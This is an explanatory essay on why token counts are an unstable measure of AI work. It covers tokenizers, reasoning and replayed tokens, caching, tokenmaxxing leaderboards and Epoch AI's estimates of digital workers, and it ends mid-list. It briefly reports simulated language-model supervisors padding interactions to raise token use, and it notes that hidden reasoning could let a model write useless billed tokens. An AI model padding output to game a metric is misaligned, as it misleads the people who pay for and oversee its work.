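# Reasoning tokens and why token counts are an unstable measure of AI work

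## Tokens, reasoning tokens and the practice of counting them as work

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, read and write text in small pieces called tokens. The companies that run the models usually charge by the token, so their customers have a running count of the tokens they use. Many managers, AI companies and forecasters now treat token counts as a measure of how much work AI does.

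A prominent example is an internal leaderboard that a Meta employee built to rank colleagues by how many tokens they used. In April 2026 the technology news outlet The Information reported that the dashboard showed more than 60 trillion tokens over a recent 30-day period. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that the leaderboard, named "Claudeonomics" after the model Claude, drew on data from more than 85,000 employees. It listed the top 250 users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". The 60 trillion tokens average roughly 700 million per employee in a month. The leaderboard went down two days after The Information's report. Meta told Munis that the employee had removed it by choice, but Gergely, in *‘Tokenmaxxing’ as a weird new trend*, writes that Meta abolished it after a backlash on social media. By then, the practice of using as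 many tokens as possible was called "tokenmaxxing".

### What a token count contains

A token may be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. In English it averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word, by the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them*. OpenAI's example is a line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, nine words that make eleven tokens. One division that gives eleven is:

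You | miss | 100 | % | of | the | shots | you | don | 't | take

The program that makes these cuts is the tokenizer. Different models use different tokenizers, so the same sentence can have a different count elsewhere.

A model reads input tokens and generates output tokens. For a model working on software, *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists task text, files and tool results as input, and reasoning, commands and code changes as output. The word "output" can be misleading, because the tokens a model generates may not be part of anything a person wanted.

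Reasoning tokens are a large part of the difference. A language model generates text one token at a time, choosing each token based on all the text before it. A reasoning model uses this to work on a problem before answering. It writes a chain of thought, intermediate text where it may break the problem into steps, try an approach, find an error and start again. The provider often hides the chain of thought from the user but bills for it as output. A one-word answer can come after thousands of reasoning tokens. Many models also have a reasoning effort setting that lets the user or developer tell the model how much to reason.

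Agents multiply token counts further. An agent is a model that works in repeated steps. It reads the task, writes a command, such as one to open a file or run a test, receives the result, and continues with further commands until it stops. At each step, the model normally has to read the earlier text again along with the new result. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 1,000 more. After 20 steps, the accumulated text is 30,000 tokens long, but the model has read 390,000 tokens of input.

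In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) examined 3.1 million calls to coding agents at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. In the median call, the model received about 400 times as many tokens as it produced, and most of the input was earlier text. At that ratio, a leaderboard that adds input and output tokens mostly counts re-reading. Re-reading may also explain the figure for Meta's top user, who used 281 billion tokens over the 30 days. That is about 108,000 tokens a second, day and night, which is hard to explain unless many agents were sending long records back and forth in parallel.

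### Who counts tokens as work

Some managers have linked an employee's value to token use. Munis reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that the company's best engineer spends the equivalent of a salary on tokens and is "5x to 10x more productive". Bosworth gave no measurement for that multiple, and the example of one outstanding engineer can't show how much the tokens contributed. An engineer at Salesforce told Gergely that a tool on employees' computers displayed a minimum expected spend of $100 on one coding tool and $70 on another.

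Forecasters use tokens to make larger claims. The research group Epoch AI, for example, converts token totals into a number of human workers. AI companies use tokens to report growth. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, published on June 25, 2026, describes how the company's own staff use ChatGPT and Codex, its agent for coding and office work. By June 2026, median output token use in the research department was 56 times its November 2025 level. It had risen 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal. OpenAI describes its workers as deploying "an exponentially growing amount of agentic labor".

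In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, the research paper that accompanies the announcement, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) calculate the median number of output tokens per person in each department, counting only employees who used either tool in the preceding 28 days. They scale the median so that November 1, 2025 equals one. The 56-fold rise over the 222 days to June 11 means a doubling about every 38 days.

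This is good evidence of a change in habits. The figure is a median, so a handful of extreme users cannot have produced it, and it leaves out input, so the re-reading described above does not inflate it. But the calculation doesn't measure what the researchers achieved, so it is not evidence that they did 56 times as much research, or that AI did 56 times as much for them. The scaling also hides the starting level, so a department that barely used AI in November could show a very large multiple from a modest total.

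Johnston and colleagues attribute the growth partly to the move from chatbots to agents, and their data on OpenAI's individual customers suggest that this effect can be large. Fewer than 1% of those customers had used Codex in the previous 28 days, yet Codex produced 16.5% of their output tokens. That implies roughly twenty times as many tokens per Codex user as per ChatGPT user, or more. Keen users adopt agents first, so the switch alone would raise an average person's count by less. Still, someone who moves the same job from a chatbot to an agent can generate far more text. OpenAI's staff also face no limits on how much AI they use, unlike employees at companies that ration it.

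Some of the growth in tokens probably does reflect larger tasks, but we can't tell how much from the token figures. Among a sample of individual Codex users, the share who made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A language model estimated those times, which are for the work users requested, whether or not Codex finished it.

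OpenAI is more careful in *Enterprise signals*, which ranks business customers by output tokens per active user. It finds that, as of June 2026, the top tenth generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. The report calls tokens "an imperfect measure of business value", since a short response can be worth far more than a long one. It still defends them as a proxy for how much work employees ask AI to take on, which is a narrower and more defensible claim than one about labour performed.

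### What a unit of work requires

People who cite token totals may mean the resources a model used, the effort that went into a task, or the work that got done. If two agents try to repair the same faulty program, one might find the fault after 50,000 tokens, while the other uses 2 million tokens, tries a dozen repairs and gives up. The failed attempt used 40 times the resources. It probably involved more effort too, though some of those tokens may have gone on repeating a step that had already failed. But only the first agent got any of the work done.

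Tokens are a reasonable first measure of resources, because providers meter them for billing. They are less suitable as a measure of accomplishment, because equal counts would have to mean equal work across tasks, models and dates. A million tokens used on a contract would have to represent as much work as a million used on a program, and a token would have to represent the same amount of work in November as in June. Litres of fuel have the same limitation as a measure of distance. They work well enough for one car on one kind of road, but badly for a mixed fleet whose vehicles are replaced every few months.

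Token counts could still roughly measure work over a large total, because individual oddities would cancel out if the average amount of work per token stayed about the same. The JetBrains data allow a partial test. Agarwal and colleagues matched the token use of 404 engineers over five weeks with their commits, the sets of changes that programmers save to a shared body of code. When an engineer used twice the usual number of tokens in a week, they made only about 10% more commits. The researchers also sorted weeks into five groups by number of commits. Within each group, token use at the 90th percentile was between 39 and 240 times that at the 10th.

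Token use increased with commits, but the increase was nearly as far from proportional for whole teams as for individual engineers. In weeks on a newly released model, token use was also about 45% higher for the same number of commits.

The main weakness of this evidence is that commits are themselves a rough measure of work. They miss design, review and research, and in a company survey 89% of technical staff's evaluations of coding agents mentioned using them that week for something besides writing code. Some of the spending that looks unproductive may therefore have gone to valuable work that left no commit. Agarwal and colleagues tried to correct for noise in the commit counts by using lines changed as a second indicator. On a scale where 1 means that tokens rise in proportion to commits, the correction raised the result from 0.26 to 0.48. That is a considerable increase, but tokens are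 still far from being a unit of work, at least in this one company.

### Goodhart's law and the lines-of-code precedent

JetBrains had not set its engineers a token target. When a company does set one, the token count becomes unreliable for another reason. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies Goodhart's observation to the AI economy.

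DORA, a research programme on the performance of software teams, has described how this happens with tokens. Its account, *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026), cites reports of developers who ran autonomous agents on nonsense projects to stay above the company average or climb the rankings. Before the leaderboard, a high count might have been a sign of an inventive way of working, but afterwards it could equally come from a pointless agent running in the background, and nobody could tell which from the count alone.

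Conaway relies here on Gergely's interviews, which have more detail. Developers at Salesforce looked up their colleagues' spending, set a target slightly above the average, and then asked a coding tool to build things unrelated to their jobs until they reached it. A Microsoft engineer, worried about seeming to use too little AI, asked a model questions that the documentation already answered, and waited ten times as long for the reply. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon staff ran trivial tasks through an internal tool. Amazon had told them that token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching anyway. These are anecdotes, mostly from unnamed employees, and nobody has established what share of tokens is used this way.

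Xu and colleagues prove that if a policy rewards expected token use, extra tokens raise the reward even when they add no verified result. They also ran simulations in which one language model played an employee supervising another on software repairs. Supervisors told to keep the interaction going got 48.8% of the repairs right, using an average of 21,100 tokens. Those told to get a correct result with few tokens got 48.2% right, using 9,400. On the hardest repairs, the supervisors told to use few tokens did clearly worse, 25.0% against 39.8%, so long interactions are not always wasteful. Because the models were following instructions, the experiment shows how many tokens padding can add, but not how often real employees pad.

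Conaway grants that leaderboards can push hesitant developers to try new tools and help a company find its most skilled users. Shopify, which Gergely credits with the first token leaderboard he knew of, later renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and its head of engineering asks the top spenders what they are building and judges the answers. Elsewhere, companies have retreated further. Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' AI use by June 2026. Amazon withdrew its leaderboard and asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", according to HR Brew's *Amazon cautions employees against tokenmaxxing as companies grapple with growing AI costs*.

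Critics of tokenmaxxing have compared it to older examples of bad targets. In Axios' *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"*, an article about a work unit that Salesforce proposes instead, the software executive Matt Calkins recalls the Soviet Union judging chandeliers by their weight. The closest precedent is in programming, where managers long measured productivity by lines of code. Lines were easy to count, but counting them rewarded padding and penalised programmers who used concise languages or found short solutions to hard problems.

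Tokens share those faults and are worse in one respect. A line of code is at least part of the product, while a token is used along the way and counted even if no product results. Lines of code also survived decades of criticism because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, the size of a program tracked the effort behind it closely enough for companies to estimate costs from it. Tokens could be useful in a similarly limited way if a given piece of work took a roughly predictable number of them.

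## The argument that converts tokens into human workers

Converting tokens into human workers requires assuming that a day's work takes a roughly predictable number of tokens. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) made this conversion for OpenAI in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, written for Epoch AI. They estimated that the company had the hardware to run about 7 million "human-equivalent digital workers" on the tasks that AI could already do.

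The estimate was made for an argument about economic growth. If a shortage of labour holds growth back, and AI could fully replace human workers, companies could enlarge the workforce as fast as they could buy chips. The stock of AI chips can double in a year, much faster than the human population can. How close the world is to such growth depends partly on how many digital workers it could run today, and the estimate addresses only that part.

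The method is a single division:

digital workers = tokens the models generate in a day ÷ tokens in one human workday

Neither number is public, so Epoch AI estimated each of them in two ways.

### The daily total

One estimate of the daily total starts from hardware. Using reporting by The Information, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. It assumed that about 44% of this, or 480,000 chips, was running models for users, while the rest was training new models or running experiments. It also assumed that the chips serving users ran at 5% to 30% of their peak speed, which gives about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day.

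A model performs roughly two operations per token for each of its active parameters, the adjustable numbers it uses to process that token. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, had 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters, so each token would take 100 billion to 600 billion operations. Dividing the total operations per day by this range gives 17 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day, which Epoch AI rounds to "10 to 100 trillion".

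The other estimate starts from usage. ChatGPT users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, almost six times as many as a year earlier, and Epoch AI projected 4 billion a day by September. At 4,000 tokens per message, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI assumed that software developers who call the model directly add a quarter of that, for a total of 20 trillion. It combined the two estimates into one with a median of 19 trillion.

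The figure of 4,000 tokens per message is hard to interpret. It equals about 3,000 words, far more than most chatbot replies, so it presumably includes hidden reasoning tokens or earlier text that the model rereads. Epoch AI doesn't specify which.

As a check, the post compared its total for OpenAI, 19 trillion tokens a day, with Google's. Google's models processed 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day, although the post gives 35 trillion. The two totals are within a factor of two of each other, but they may count different things. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a later total from Google very likely includes both input and output tokens. Epoch AI tried a ratio of eight input tokens to one output token for that later total. At the same ratio, Google's 2025 figure would include only about 3.5 trillion output tokens a day, less than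 a fifth of OpenAI's total.

Any such total also goes out of date quickly. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Updating the 19 trillion figure only for growth in computing capacity would soon make it much too low.

### Two sizes of human workday

Epoch AI first estimated the tokens in a human workday from the speed of thought, since people think many more words than they say or write. It assumed a worker thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, which is about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

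Epoch AI doesn't accept this conclusion as it stands, though it calls it "really tempting", because the conclusion depends on a token of human thought being worth the same as a token from GPT-5. There is little reason to expect that, since a worker's inner monologue includes thoughts unrelated to work, such as lunch plans, and GPT-5's reasoning includes false starts that no person would have made.

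The alternative is to count the tokens GPT-5 uses on work that takes a person a known time. This relies on METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) rated models by their "time horizon", the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on METR's software tasks that take a person an hour, such as fixing a faulty program. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so the same 19 trillion tokens convert to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

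Epoch AI combined the two workdays to get a median of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median seems to come from the software tasks, because 7 million is almost exactly in the middle of their range on a multiplicative scale. An even blend with the 80 million from thinking speed, on the same scale, would be nearer 25 million.

For comparison, Epoch AI notes that the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff and the leading AI companies together have roughly 10,000. Seven million workers would be a small part of the world's workforce, but they would be a very large number if a company put them all to work on AI research.

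### Dividing by the brain

Some earlier forecasts compared computers with brains instead of counting tokens. The usual figure for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations a second. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith judged that this would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day are about 1.2 × 10²⁰ a second, so this method gives roughly 100,000 workers.

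Epoch AI describes that result as "around 500× smaller than our estimate", but 7 million divided by 100,000 is 70. The summary of Denain and colleagues' post also gives the number of workers OpenAI deploys as "tens of millions", while the text gives 7 million. A draft estimate of about 50 million would explain both discrepancies, though that is a guess.

Even a factor of 70 overstates the disagreement, because the two methods assume different working hours. The token method divides a full day of machine output by eight hours of human thought or work, while the brain method compares the machines with a brain that runs around the clock. If the brain method also assumes an eight-hour day, the same hardware matches about 350,000 workers, and the gap shrinks to a factor of 20.

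The brain method's one advantage is that its worker count doesn't rise when a model writes more tokens. But it estimates what the hardware might do with ideal software, whereas the token method at least starts from the tokens an existing model used on actual tasks.

### What has to be true

For the token method to give a meaningful headcount, five premises have to hold:

1. We know how many tokens the models generate in a day.
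2. A human workday has an equivalent in tokens.
3. A unit of work takes about the same number of tokens from one task to the next.
4. It takes about the same number whichever model does it, and at whatever reasoning effort.
5. Both sides of the division count the same kind of token.

Epoch AI concedes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, and gives this as a reason not to rely on a one-to-one exchange or on software tasks alone. Multiplying by eight also treats a workday as eight separate one-hour jobs, but an agent on a single eight-hour job has to keep track of much more. Human time is also a weak guide to how many tokens a task will take.

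The two numbers in the division also come from different activities. In the usage-based estimate, four fifths of the tokens come from ChatGPT, where people ask for recipes and help with homework, while the software workday comes from a model doing programming tasks. The hardware wouldn't generate tokens at the same rate if OpenAI redirected it to programming, so the mismatch matters even if Epoch AI is, reasonably, estimating what the hardware could do after such a switch. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's Blackwell chips worldwide, all running one large open model, could generate 20 billion output tokens a second when each request contained 8,000 input tokens, but only 500 million a second when each contained 128,000, as an agent's requests often do. A fleet that produces 19 trillion tokens a day in short conversations would produce far fewer in long agent sessions.

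Epoch AI estimates that the 60 trillion tokens on Meta's leaderboard come to around 1 million output tokens per employee per day. At the exchange rate based on thinking speed, each Meta employee was directing about four digital workers. At the rate based on software tasks, each had between 0.125 and 1.25. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. An engineer who spent the full amount would have 21 digital workers at the first rate and between 0.6 and 6 at the second.

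### Input tokens and output tokens

Counting the wrong type of token can change the answer more than any of this. In *Compute as People*, caseymilkweed quotes METR's figures for agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. The agents used an average of about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens in an eight-hour run. Suppose, for illustration, that one such run equals one human workday. Then 19 trillion tokens a day would supply 38 million workers if we count only output tokens, but about 640,000 if we count input tokens too.

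Epoch AI's token estimate for a software workday appears to count only output tokens. Epoch AI doesn't state this explicitly, but a footnote in its post calculates GPT-5's cost for a one-hour task by pricing all 100,000 to 1 million tokens at $10 per million, the output price. The RE-Bench figures also support this reading, since their output is a little below Epoch AI's range of 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a workday and their input is far above it.

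The daily total is less clear, because Epoch AI writes of tokens that models "process", "produce" and "generate" as though these were the same. The hardware estimate divides all of OpenAI's computing by the operations per token. This counts input and output together, because a model also performs about two operations per active parameter on each new input token. If the 19 trillion contained eight input tokens for every output token, only about 2.1 trillion would be output, and the 7 million workers would shrink to about 800,000. That is still inside Epoch AI's interval, but only about a ninth of the headline figure.

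### Rival figures for a workday

Other forecasters have assumed very different numbers of tokens in a human workday. Several based their estimates on the speed of thought before Epoch AI did. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, calculated that the chips used to train GPT-4 could generate about 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second per worker. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, estimated a person's inner monologue at 100 tokens a minute, a sixth of Davidson's rate. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, projects that a leading company will run about 1 million copies of an AI by the end of 2027. Each would think at 500 words a second, 50 times human speed, which implies that a person thinks at 10 words a second.

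01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) defines a "digital employee" as an agent that generates 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week, or 2.9 million output tokens in an eight-hour day. It leaves out input tokens, on the grounds that the system can store earlier text and reuse it with little computation. The daily figure doesn't measure human work, since a model that wrote twice as fast would have twice as many tokens in its workday. The article estimates that the world's hardware could support 6.8 million such employees. It says each could match 10 to 100 people at writing code and documents, but at most one person at operating ordinary desktop software. Depending on the task, the same hardware could therefore equal fewer than 6.8 million people or as many as 680 million.

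Estimates of the tokens in a workday are much larger when they include input. One forecast of AI's electricity demand first assumed that eight hours of human work took 40 million to 1,300 million tokens. A reader pointed its author to costs published by SemiAnalysis, a research firm whose analysts use agents to build charts and financial models. By the reader's rough estimate, the firm paid $7 to $30 for Claude Opus 4.7 to do eight hours of human work. At about $1 per million tokens, that amount buys 7 million to 30 million tokens. The author then cut the forecast's central figure from about 140 million tokens to about 10 million.

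The price per token is low because most of the tokens are stored input, which providers sell at a discount. SemiAnalysis reports about 300 input tokens for every output token in its use of a coding agent. If its analysts' other work has a similar ratio, the 7 million to 30 million tokens include only 23,000 to 100,000 output tokens, less than half the number Epoch AI assigns to a day of human thought.

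The table divides the same 19 trillion tokens a day by the token count for each workday. For the rows that count all tokens, the result makes sense only if the 19 trillion also includes input tokens.

| Workday | Tokens in eight hours | What it counts | Workers from 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 48,000 | Human thought | 400 million |
| Epoch AI, thinking speed | 240,000 | Human thought | 80 million |
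| Davidson | 288,000 | Human thought | 66 million |
| AI 2027 | 384,000 | Human thought | 49 million |
| RE-Bench, from caseymilkweed | 499,000 | Output | 38 million |
| Epoch AI, software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | Apparently output | 2.4 to 24 million |
| 01.me | 2.9 million | Output | 6.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis costs, reader's estimate | 7 to 30 million | All tokens | 630,000 to 2.7 million |
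| RE-Bench, from caseymilkweed | 29.5 million | All tokens | 640,000 |
| Electricity forecast, first version | 40 to 1,300 million | All tokens | 15,000 to 475,000 |

The largest result is more than 25,000 times the smallest. Much of that gap comes from mixing input with output, but even the four figures for human thought, which are all meant to measure the same thing, differ by a factor of eight.

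Three published headcounts are close to one another, but only by coincidence. Epoch AI's 7 million is for OpenAI alone, while 01.me's 6.8 million and caseymilkweed's 8 million are for the whole world, at dates more than a year apart. caseymilkweed derives its figure from prices. In METR's tests, about $80 of model use replaced 13 hours of human labour, or roughly $6 an hour, which would rent an H100 for half an hour. If one H100 therefore does the work of two people, the 4 million H100 equivalents that Nvidia had installed by the end of 2024 could do the work of 8 million.

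### Epoch AI's defence and its 2026 estimate

Denain and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They call the estimate a "speculative back-of-the-envelope calculation", limit it to tasks that AI can already do, and warn readers not to conclude that 7 million people are about to lose their jobs. They combined two workdays because they didn't know how many human tokens equal one GPT-5 token, and they kept a wide interval, with an upper end 750 times its lower end. They expect the number to become more meaningful as AI learns to do more, at least as a lower bound on AI's economic impact, since AI will also do things that no person can.

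Limiting the argument to tasks that AI can do is a good answer to the objection that AI can't do most jobs, but it doesn't fix the exchange rate between tokens and workers, because token counts also vary among those tasks. The interval is appropriately wide, given how little anyone knows about GPT-5's size or OpenAI's traffic. But whether to count input tokens is a matter of definition, which forecasters can settle before they convert tokens into workers. The claim about a lower bound also depends on a stable exchange rate. If later models use more tokens on the same task, a growing token total will overstate the growth in workers.

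In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, published by Epoch AI a year later, Li and Bye (2026) instead count agents (continuously running sessions of a model) and their working hours, without using a token equivalent for a human day. They use shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component that limits AI chip production, to calculate how many chips the industry could produce from 2025 through 2027. They then multiply that number by how many agents each chip could run at once.

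Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the result at 33 million to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, slightly more than four full-time jobs, so these agents would work as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million employees. The estimate covers the whole industry's chips and a later date, so it isn't a revision of the 7 million.

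Counting hours avoids having to decide how many tokens a person thinks in a day or whether input counts, but it assumes that an hour of an agent's running time can stand for an hour of a person's work. Li and Bye acknowledge that they compare only hours, that agents can work much faster than people, and that the quality of the work varies. The count also depends heavily on the model. Li and Bye calculate that with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, at least 11 times as many. Those agents would work as many hours as 8 billion people.

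## Why one token is not a fixed quantity

A token can represent a different amount of text in each model, and it can take a different amount of computing in the same model an hour later. A litre of fuel is always the same amount of fuel, even though litres may be a poor measure of distance. Dividing a company's daily tokens by the tokens in a workday only makes sense if both numbers use the same unit.

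### The same text in different tokenizers

To build a tokenizer, a program repeatedly merges the character sequences that most often occur together in a large collection of text, until the vocabulary reaches the size its designers want. Common strings end up as single tokens, and rare ones take several. Each company uses its own text and vocabulary size, so their tokenizers split the same text differently.

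*How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text. For most kinds, including essays, code and web pages, token counts from the most and least compact tokenizers differed by roughly 20% to 50%. For emojis and long strings of digits, they differed by 100%. The word "antidisestablishmentarianism" is five tokens for Grok, six for GPT-5 and nine for early Llama models. The rule that a token is three quarters of a word was also rough. DeepSeek's and Mistral's tokenizers averaged closer to 0.6 words per token on the 10,000 most common English words, and the average was 0.35 to 0.45 for words picked at random from a dictionary.

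Token counts also depend on the language of the text, and tokenizers differ far more in some languages than in English. In *Token-as-a-Utility*, Aun, Liew and colleagues (2026) used 16 tokenizers to count the tokens in 1,012 sentences, each available in 18 languages. With Llama 3's tokenizer, the Tamil sentences needed 7.65 times as many tokens as the English ones, but with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 they needed only 1.47 times as many. Across all 16 tokenizers, the highest count for the English sentences was 1.22 times the lowest, while for Tamil and Khmer it was more than five times the lowest. Two agents with different tokenizers could therefore write the same report in Tamil, and one would seem, by token count, to have done five times as much work.

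The choice of tokenizer can have a much smaller effect on token counts for reasoning that models write in English. To check its own comparisons, *OckBench* (2025) applied several mainstream tokenizers to one model's complete outputs, including long reasoning, and the totals differed by at most 10%.

That result predates Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026 with a new tokenizer and the same price per token. Anthropic said the same input would become 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, keeps its own count of roughly four characters per token alongside each provider's count. Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, used the two counts to compare over a million requests from customers who had switched from Opus 4.6, and found a larger increase, to 1.32 to 1.45 times as many tokens for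 equivalent text. Playcode, which sells an app-building service, counted the tokens in identical files and found that the newest Claude tokenizer produces 1.4 times as many as OpenAI's for English prose and 1.5 to 1.73 times as many for code.

Claude Sonnet 5 also has a new tokenizer, which Anthropic says produces about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6's for the same text. Suppose a company's agents write text that comes to 100 million output tokens a day on Sonnet 4.6. The same text would come to about 130 million on Sonnet 5. At 240,000 tokens per workday, Epoch AI's figure based on the speed of thought, the company's count of digital workers would rise from 417 to 542, even though the text hasn't changed. Its daily bill for output would fall from $1,500 to $1,300, because Anthropic cut the output price from $15 to $10 per million tokens. In practice, the count would probably rise further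 because Sonnet 5, unlike Sonnet 4.6, reasons by default.

### Replayed text and caching

An agent's total depends even more on replay, the earlier text that the model has to read again at every step.

An agent that needs ten steps might start with 5,000 tokens of instructions and tool definitions and a 500-token prompt. At each step the model writes 600 reasoning tokens and 200 tokens of visible output, which is a command in the first nine steps and the answer in the last. Each command returns 2,000 tokens of results. If the software sends everything except the reasoning back to the model at each step, the model reads 5,500 tokens at the first step, 7,700 at the second and 25,300 at the tenth.

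| Kind of token | Tokens | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | 500 | 0.3% |
| Instructions and tool definitions, first reading | 5,000 | 3.1% |
| Tool results, first reading | 18,000 | 11.1% |
| Replay | 130,500 | 80.6% |
| Reasoning | 6,000 | 3.7% |
| Commands and answer | 2,000 | 1.2% |
| Total | 162,000 | 100% |

If the same agent needs 20 steps, its output doubles but its total more than triples, to 544,000 tokens. According to *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), the prompt grows in proportion to the number of tool calls, so the cumulative input grows with the square of that number. The paper also describes an agent that avoids most of this growth by giving the model a short record of each completed step instead of the full history. Two companies could therefore use the same model for the same job and report very different totals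 only because their software handles history differently.

Replay also makes a task's token count depend on what came earlier in the session. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) analyses coding sessions in which the model reread an average of 70,000 tokens per turn in the first tenth of a session and 372,000 in the last tenth. If a programmer keeps the same session open all day, a simple question uses far more tokens late in the day than in the morning.

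Providers make replay cheaper through caching. When a model reads a token, it calculates internal values, called keys and values, that it uses to process later tokens. OpenAI's guidance to developers explains that the provider can save these values for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another request starts with the same text. The match has to be exact, so an edit near the start of the prompt means the model must process everything after it again. Anthropic normally charges a tenth of the input price for tokens it reads from the cache, and 1.25 times the input price for tokens it stores there for five minutes.

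At Opus 4.7's prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the ten-step run would cost 97 cents without caching. It would cost about 41 cents if all the replay came from the cache and the provider stored all the new input there. With caching, replay makes up 81% of the tokens but 16% of the bill, while output makes up 5% of the tokens and 49% of the bill. Summerville found that the new tokenizer raised costs by 12% to 27% for all but the shortest prompts, less than it raised token counts, largely because many of the extra tokens were cached.

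Cached tokens can still make up most of a bill, because a commercial agent's startup instructions are long. In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) analyzed the cost of 2,848 runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Writing text to the cache and reading it back accounted for about 87% of the cost they could reconstruct. In a related set of sessions, they attributed about three quarters of the cost to Claude Code's own instructions and tool definitions, and most of those tokens were the same in every run, whatever the task. They also tested software that shortens tool results before the model reads them. The most aggressive version removed 38% of those tokens, but the bill rose by 7%. They found that shortening could lead the model to search again or take extra turns, and each extra turn resends the whole history.

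A cached token also needs more computing than its discount suggests, because the model must still read the saved keys and values for every new token it generates. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, Aun and colleagues found that a cached input token used 58% as much computing resource as a fresh one when the answer was 420 tokens long. Providers typically charge 5% to 10% as much for a cached token as for a fresh one and recover the difference through the price of output.

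Caching doesn't reduce the token count, as *FlowPlan* (2026) points out, but it makes the count easier to misread. The sessions in *Re-Reading Is Not Free* contained about a billion tokens, with 260 read from the cache for each one generated. The input field in the provider's usage record leaves out every token that passed through the cache, so an analyst who added the input and output fields would find fewer than 4 million tokens.

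### Hidden reasoning and the audit of token counts

Customers can count the text they send but usually not the model's reasoning, because many providers show only a summary of it. They do this partly to stop competitors from training models on the full version.

Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* estimated in 2025 how much text the providers withhold. Nous Research, which develops open models, divided the number of visible characters in the reasoning and answer by the number of output tokens billed. Open models showed 3 to 3.4 characters per token, about what a tokenizer normally gives, so their visible reasoning was probably complete. Gemini models showed about one character per token, and OpenAI's models and most of Anthropic's showed about 0.3. At that rate, a bill for 10,000 tokens comes with about 3,000 characters of text, while an open model would show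 more than 30,000. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, the visible text didn't get longer when the hidden reasoning did, so customers couldn't use it to estimate how much reasoning was hidden.

Some providers report the number of reasoning tokens separately, but Nous Research found that these figures were often unreliable. Anthropic's models returned the length of the reasoning summary instead of the reasoning itself. Other models sometimes returned a reasoning count larger than the total output, which is impossible. When a figure failed such checks and no reasoning was visible, Nous Research estimated the number of reasoning tokens by subtracting the answer's estimated length, at 3.1 characters per token, from the billed total.

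Later papers found the same gap between reported token counts and visible reasoning. In one set of tests in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), Google reported an average of 1,687 reasoning tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the visible reasoning came to only about 359. The paper calls the reported counts "highly inflated", though this gap would be expected if Google shows a summary and bills for the original reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used an OpenAI model to assess 22 human rights cases. The model used an average of 1,700 to 3,500 reasoning tokens per case, depending on the instructions, and under one set of instructions half of the reasoning summaries were empty.

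A provider could exploit this by reporting more tokens than its model generated, or by having the model write useless ones. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls both practices token inflation and argues for audits. Researchers have since proposed several:

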